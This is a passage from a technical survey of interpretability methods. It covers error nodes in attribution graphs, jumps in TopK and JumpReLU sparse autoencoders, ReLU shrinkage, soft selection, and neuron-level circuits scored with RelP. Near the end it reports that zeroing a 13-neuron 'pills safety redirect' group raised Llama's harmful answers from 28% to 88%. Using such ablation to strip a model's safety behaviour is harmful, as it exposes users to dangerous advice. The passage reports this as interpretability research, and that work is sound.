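The gap between the two scores grows as paths get longer. In a chain of ten steps where each node gets 10% of its input from an error, completeness is 0.90 but replacement is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A graph can therefore explain each step fairly well while most of the path from prompt to output still depends on errors.

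Der and colleagues used both kinds of score for graphs whose nodes describe whole turns of a conversation. They also tested these graphs' edges by intervening on the source feature and measuring the target's pre-activation. In 36,000 tests across three types of SAE, almost every effect had the predicted sign. Because pre-activations don't jump, this is good evidence for the edges but doesn't show how much the errors change when features switch.

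Completeness and replacement scores have the same limitation, because they describe only the run the researcher used to build the graph. In the running example at u = 2, the SAE reconstructs x perfectly, so its error is 0 and contributes nothing to the output. Setting u to 0 moves 0.8 into the error. A high score on the original prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the features will still explain the model after an intervention.

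*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) uses "completeness" in a different sense. The paper builds attribution graphs for FLUX.1, a model that generates images from text by removing noise in several steps. Each graph explains the pre-activation of one feature. Before pruning, the contributions of earlier features, errors and inputs add up exactly to that pre-activation, apart from a constant. The paper then measures how far the sum is off after pruning. Pruning the graphs to about 40% of their nodes and a tenth of their edges increased the average discrepancy by about 4 percentage points.

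That check measures whether the graph still accounts for the total, including the part that comes from errors. Mazur and colleagues never prune the error nodes, however small their contribution. They also add a second kind of unexplained node for features whose inputs they did not have time to trace. They limit each graph to 1,000 backward passes, which take about 40 minutes on an H100 GPU. Some of the unexplained material in their graphs therefore comes from the limit on computation rather than a failure of the transcoders.

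### Honest accounts or a gap in the explanation?

Marks and colleagues defend error nodes as part of a "principled decomposition of model behaviors" into features and a remainder that their SAEs don't yet capture. There is a good case for this view, since a graph without error nodes would either describe a different model or hide that something is missing. Error nodes let readers see where the explanation stops. They can also help readers judge an SAE, since circuits built from better SAEs generally attributed less of the total effect to errors.

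An exact total is not evidence that the features explain anything, because the features and the error add up to x for every SAE, including one with random weights. If all of an SAE's features were inactive, the error would contain everything except the constant vector, and the sum would still be exact. Marks and colleagues accept that whatever their SAEs miss remains uninterpretable. When residual-stream errors are necessary for most of a model's performance, as in the agreement tasks, a circuit diagram explains how the named features contribute but not how the model computes some of them.

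A circuit can be useful even if its error nodes are left unexplained. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They found a circuit of 67 features and disabled the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, most of which related to gender. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy at identifying profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The share of its answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. They did this without interpreting or removing the error nodes, so those nodes can't have carried much usable information about gender in this task.

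The more serious objection is that keeping an error fixed after an intervention assumes the intervention would not have changed it. This assumption is often badly wrong for SAEs with jumps, although a fixed error is harmless when it describes a single run. Reducing the error on ordinary inputs may not help much. The SAEs for Pythia-160M left only 6–7% of the variance unexplained, the least of any pair that Li tested. Yet when zeroing a feature changed their active set, switching accounted for nearly as large a share of the change as in the other TopK pairs.

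## Can the jump be avoided by using other features or units?

The jumps come from the SAE's selection rule, not from the language model, so a researcher can avoid them by changing the rule or by working without an SAE. Plain ReLU and soft selection both make activations continuous, but plain ReLU distorts their size and soft selection leaves far more features active. Using the model's own neurons requires no encoder and leaves no reconstruction error, but single neurons are harder to interpret than SAE features.

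### What ReLU costs

In Li's comparison on the same model and layers, a graph of active features had a median error of 0.075 with ReLU SAEs and 0.794 with TopK SAEs. The drawback of ReLU SAEs is that their activations are systematically too small, a problem called shrinkage.

As the example with features A, B and C showed, a ReLU can screen out values below 1 only by subtracting 1 from every value above it. Multiplying the results by 2 afterwards only partly compensates:

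| Value before selection | JumpReLU, threshold 1 | ReLU after subtracting 1 | The same, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

No single multiplier on the ReLU's output corrects all three values. Doubling the output corrects the value of 2.0, but leaves 1.2 too small and makes 3.0 too large.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues' paper on Gated SAEs describes a feature that is present in half of all inputs. When it is absent, noise produces values around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, the values centre on 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A ReLU that starts at 0 measures the feature correctly but is also active on half of the inputs that lack it. A ReLU that starts at 1 is active on only about 16% of the inputs that lack the feature, but it lowers the average activation when the feature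 is present from 2 to 1. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 has the same rate of false activations and keeps the average at about 2.

The usual training penalty on the size of activations causes shrinkage too. Suppose the correct activation is 1 and the penalty has a weight of 1. Training then minimises

(1 − f)² + f

and the minimum is at f = 0.5, so the SAE reports half of the correct value. With a penalty weight of λ, every active feature loses λ/2, so weak activations lose the largest share.

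Shrinkage moves part of each feature's activation into the error. In the running example, where x = 0.8 + 0.3u and m = 2x, a ReLU that starts at 1 gives the downstream feature an activation of 0.4 at u = 2 and leaves an error of 1.0. At u = 0, the feature is 0 and the error is 0.8. Changing u from 2 to 0 therefore lowers m by 0.8 through the feature and by 0.4 through the error. With JumpReLU, the contributions were −2.8 through the feature and +1.6 through the error. The ReLU version has no large opposing contributions, and averaging the gradient along the path gives both contributions exactly. But its feature accounts for only 0.4 of the original activation of 1.4, while the JumpReLU feature accounted for all of it.

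### Why SAE developers moved away from ReLU

Developers gave up ReLU mainly because the newer rules reconstruct activations better. In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared ReLU and Gated SAEs by replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. Their score is 100% if the replacement does no harm and 0% if it does as much harm as setting the activations to zero. The table shows four of their SAEs for the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B. The last column compares the size of the reconstructions with the size that would minimise the error.

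| SAE | Active features per token | Score | Relative size of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 10.4 | 91.9% | 0.77 |
| Gated | 10.0 | 96.7% | 1.00 |
| ReLU | 27.8 | 97.2% | 0.88 |
| Gated | 12.3 | 97.1% | 1.00 |

The ReLU SAE needed more than twice as many active features as the Gated SAE to reach about 97%, even though it had 50% more features in total. It had the extra features because Gated SAEs take more computation to train.

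Correcting the shrinkage after training doesn't close this gap. In a small one-layer model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of a trained ReLU SAE and learned a new scale and offset for each feature's activation. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the Gated SAE's improvement, so most of the benefit must come from learning better directions. The correction can also bring the jump back. If a feature switches on at 1 and its activation is then measured from 0, the activation jumps from 0 to 1. Rajamanoharan and colleagues mention that discarding weak activations after training might also help ReLU SAEs, but this cutoff would also create a jump.

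The loss in interpretability from using ReLU seems smaller. Raters judged whether they could explain each feature, on a scale from 0 (no) to 2 (yes), without knowing which SAE it came from. Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average than ReLU features, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. Rajamanoharan and colleagues collected 405 ratings in the later study that introduced JumpReLU SAEs. They found JumpReLU, Gated and TopK features about equally interpretable, but didn't include plain ReLU.

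None of the five open releases compared by He and colleagues (2026) uses plain ReLU. The largest recent TopK release, *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), contains 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen models. Each group covers every layer of its model and keeps either 50 or 100 features active. He and colleagues chose JumpReLU because earlier work had found it slightly better than Gated and TopK SAEs and because it had performed well in Gemma Scope. Their stated reasons did not include attribution. A researcher who wants ReLU SAEs for a recent model would probably have to train them, although ReLU transcoders are available for several models.

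### Soft selection

TopK jumps because each feature is either fully in or fully out. A soft version gives each feature a fractional weight instead. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, train SAEs with such a rule:

f_i = p_i × z_i, where every weight p_i is between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to k

Here z_i is the pre-activation after a ReLU. A temperature setting controls how sharply the rule separates high pre-activations from low ones. As the temperature approaches zero, the weights approach 1 for the top k features and 0 for the rest.

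A simplified rule of this kind can be applied to the earlier example with k = 1, in which P, Q and R had pre-activations of 1.4, 1.3 and 0.2 and an intervention lowered P to 1.2. Let each weight be

p_i = sigm((z_i − c)/T)

where T is the temperature and c is a cutoff that makes the weights add up to 1. At T = 0.1, the weights of P and Q are 0.62 and 0.38 before the intervention and 0.38 and 0.62 after it. The last column of the table gives the error of the gradient's prediction as a share of the true change.

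| Rule | P before | P after | Q before | Q after | Error of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard TopK | 1.40 | 0 | 0 | 1.30 | 93% |
| Soft, T = 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 7% |
| Soft, T = 0.01 | 1.39 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.29 | 86% |

At the higher temperature, the gradient predicts both changes well. It also accounts for the competition between the features, in which lowering P lowers the cutoff and so raises Q's weight. At the lower temperature, the activations are almost the same as with hard TopK, and the gradient is nearly as unreliable. The function is still continuous, but it changes so steeply around the tie that the slope at the clean run is a poor guide to the function's values beyond the tie.

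The soft rule therefore helps attribution only at temperatures where the selection is blurred, which has two drawbacks. Features near the cutoff shrink, as P does from 1.40 to 0.87. Also, no weight is exactly zero, so every feature with a positive pre-activation stays active. Even R has a weight of about 0.00001 at T = 0.1.

Stępień and colleagues' SAEs for Gemma-2-2B have 16,384 features. If a tenth of them had positive pre-activations, about 1,600 would be active on each token, compared with 20 in the sparsest SAEs. Connecting two such SAEs at one token position would require about 2.6 million edges instead of 400. A graph that size is too large to read, and someone who wants only the new activations can usually get them faster by rerunning the layer.

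Discarding the tiny weights would restore sparsity but create small jumps, and it could also lose information. Stępień and colleagues warn that at low temperatures an SAE can "hide" information in features with extremely small weights. For example, a long decoder vector could turn a tiny activation into a sizeable contribution to the reconstruction.

To prevent this, they switch to hard TopK for the last phase of training and keep it when the SAE is in use, so the finished SAE jumps like any other TopK SAE. Its features can also switch in another way, because its k varies by input. A small network predicts k from the model's activation, and the SAE rounds the result to a whole number. If an intervention raises the prediction from 20.4 to 20.6, one more feature switches on, even if the ranking of the features stays the same. The rounding has a derivative of zero, so the gradient doesn't include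 this change either.

SoftSAE addresses a different problem, which is that complex inputs need more features than simple ones. With a target of 80 active features on Gemma-2-2B, it explained 87.4% of the variance using about 74 features, while TopK explained 88.2% using 80. Training took about 6 hours instead of 2.5, and the soft rule becomes a bottleneck in SAEs with many features.

### Neurons instead of features

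A researcher can also attribute outputs to the model's own neurons. An MLP block expands the residual stream into a longer list of numbers, its neurons, and then projects this list back to the stream's original size. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each layer has 14,336 neurons. The MLP's output is exactly the sum of each neuron's activation times a fixed direction. This sum resembles an SAE's reconstruction, but it needs no encoder and leaves no error. Nor do the activations jump, because the model computes them with a smooth function:

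SiLU(x) = x · sigm(x)

Neurons had looked like a poor choice because Marks and colleagues' neuron circuits needed far more nodes than their feature circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, object that such comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the projection has mixed all the neurons together. The activations before the projection are more natural units, because the model applies its nonlinear function to each of them separately.

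They repeated the subject–verb agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to score the nodes and 40 other pairs to test the resulting circuit. They measured faithfulness as Marks and colleagues had, with only the circuit intact. They also disabled only the circuit to check that the model's preference for the correct verb disappeared. For comparison, they used the *Llama Scope* SAEs and allowed error nodes in the circuits.

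With integrated gradients scoring the nodes, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Scoring with relevance patching (RelP) removed the remaining difference. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and circuits of about 200 were nearly perfect on both tests. The node counts may have favoured the SAEs, since each error node counted as one node even though it contains 4,096 numbers.

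In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, neuron circuits also came close to circuits of Gemma Scope features. This is good evidence that neuron circuits can be small, but the comparison with SAEs covers only one grammatical task.

### How RelP replaces nonlinearities

RelP leaves the forward pass unchanged. In the backward pass, it treats part of each nonlinear operation as a constant, so that what remains is linear:

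| Operation | What the backward pass holds constant |
|---|---|
| SiLU, x · sigm(x) | sigm(x) |
| Normalisation, x divided by its overall size | the size |
| Attention, a weighted sum over token positions | the weights |

For example, SiLU(2) is 1.76. The true slope at 2 is 1.09, so gradient times input gives 2.18, which is 24% too high. RelP uses sigm(2), or 0.88, as the slope, and 0.88 × 2 gives the correct 1.76. The relative error is larger near x = −1.28, where SiLU has its lowest point. The true slope there is zero, so gradient times input gives zero even though the output is −0.28. RelP uses a slope of 0.22, which gives the correct −0.28.

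RelP's slope for SiLU is the average slope between 0 and x. DeepLIFT uses the same slope if its reference input is zero. RelP is not exact for a change between two nonzero values. If x falls from 2 to 1, SiLU falls by 1.03, but RelP predicts a fall of 0.88.

Llama's MLPs also multiply the result of SiLU by a second number that depends on the input. Without a correction, each MLP would double the credit, so a path through ten MLPs would get about 1,000 times too much. RelP prevents this by halving the gradient at each product. The scores then add up to the correct total after one backward pass, whereas Arora and colleagues used ten passes for integrated gradients.

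RelP would not solve the problem of jumps in an SAE's encoder. JumpReLU, like SiLU, multiplies its input by a gate, but the gate is a step instead of a smooth curve. If RelP holds the step constant, it gets the ordinary derivatives, 1 for an active feature and 0 for an inactive one. In the running example, it would therefore make the same errors as attribution patching. When u goes from 2 to 0, it would predict that the downstream feature's activation changes by −0.6, but the true change is −1.4. When u goes from 0 to 2, it would predict no change, but the true change is +1.4. Neuron circuits avoid the problem with any scoring method because they have no encoder.

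Arora and colleagues also tested edges between neurons directly, which neither Marks and colleagues nor Kharlapenko and colleagues had fully done for SAE features. They kept only the strongest edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. With RelP scores, about a tenth of the edges preserved more than 80% of the model's performance, and RelP did better than integrated gradients. Its advantage was less clear on a benchmark of larger components, such as whole MLPs and attention heads, where its average score equalled that of ordinary attribution patching.

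Neurons don't give a complete account of a model's computation either. RelP holds the attention weights constant, so it can't explain why the model attends to one token instead of another. SiLU almost never outputs exactly zero, so nearly every neuron is active on every token. Researchers get a small neuron circuit only by discarding low-scoring neurons, so its size depends on the cutoff they choose.

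### Can anyone read a neuron?

The main objection to using neurons is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which is what led researchers to SAEs. Arora and colleagues found examples in their circuits, including a neuron important for verb agreement that is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. They also left out 12 neurons that were active in every task and so were not informative about any particular one.

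They reply in part that SAE features have similar faults. A feature can merge several concepts or split one concept into many, and an SAE also leaves an unexplained error. They also show that neuron circuits can be informative. When they asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, but changing the "state" group did not alter its top answer.

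They concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They propose an automated pipeline, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *ADAG*. For every neuron in a circuit, the pipeline calculates which input tokens contributed to the neuron's activation and which possible next tokens the neuron made more or less likely. It then groups neurons with similar profiles, and a language model writes a description of each group. A second model uses each description to predict the group's profile, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual profiles.

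On eight hand-made groups from the Dallas example, the language model's descriptions of what drives a group scored 0.77 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.78. For descriptions of a group's effect on the output, the model scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the pipeline kept the best of 20 attempts for each group.

The pipeline also found groups with strong effects in a case that nobody had sorted by hand. One prompt sometimes leads Llama to give dangerous advice about taking pills. Zeroing a group of 13 neurons, described as "pills safety redirect", raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, but also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%.

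These results show that people can interpret groups of neurons, but they don't show that each neuron has a single meaning. The groups also depend on the prompts and on how many groups the researcher chooses, so "pills safety redirect" describes what those 13 neurons do on variants of one prompt. An SAE feature has a fixed direction, so researchers can check where it is active in any text, whereas a group of neurons may need a new description for each task.
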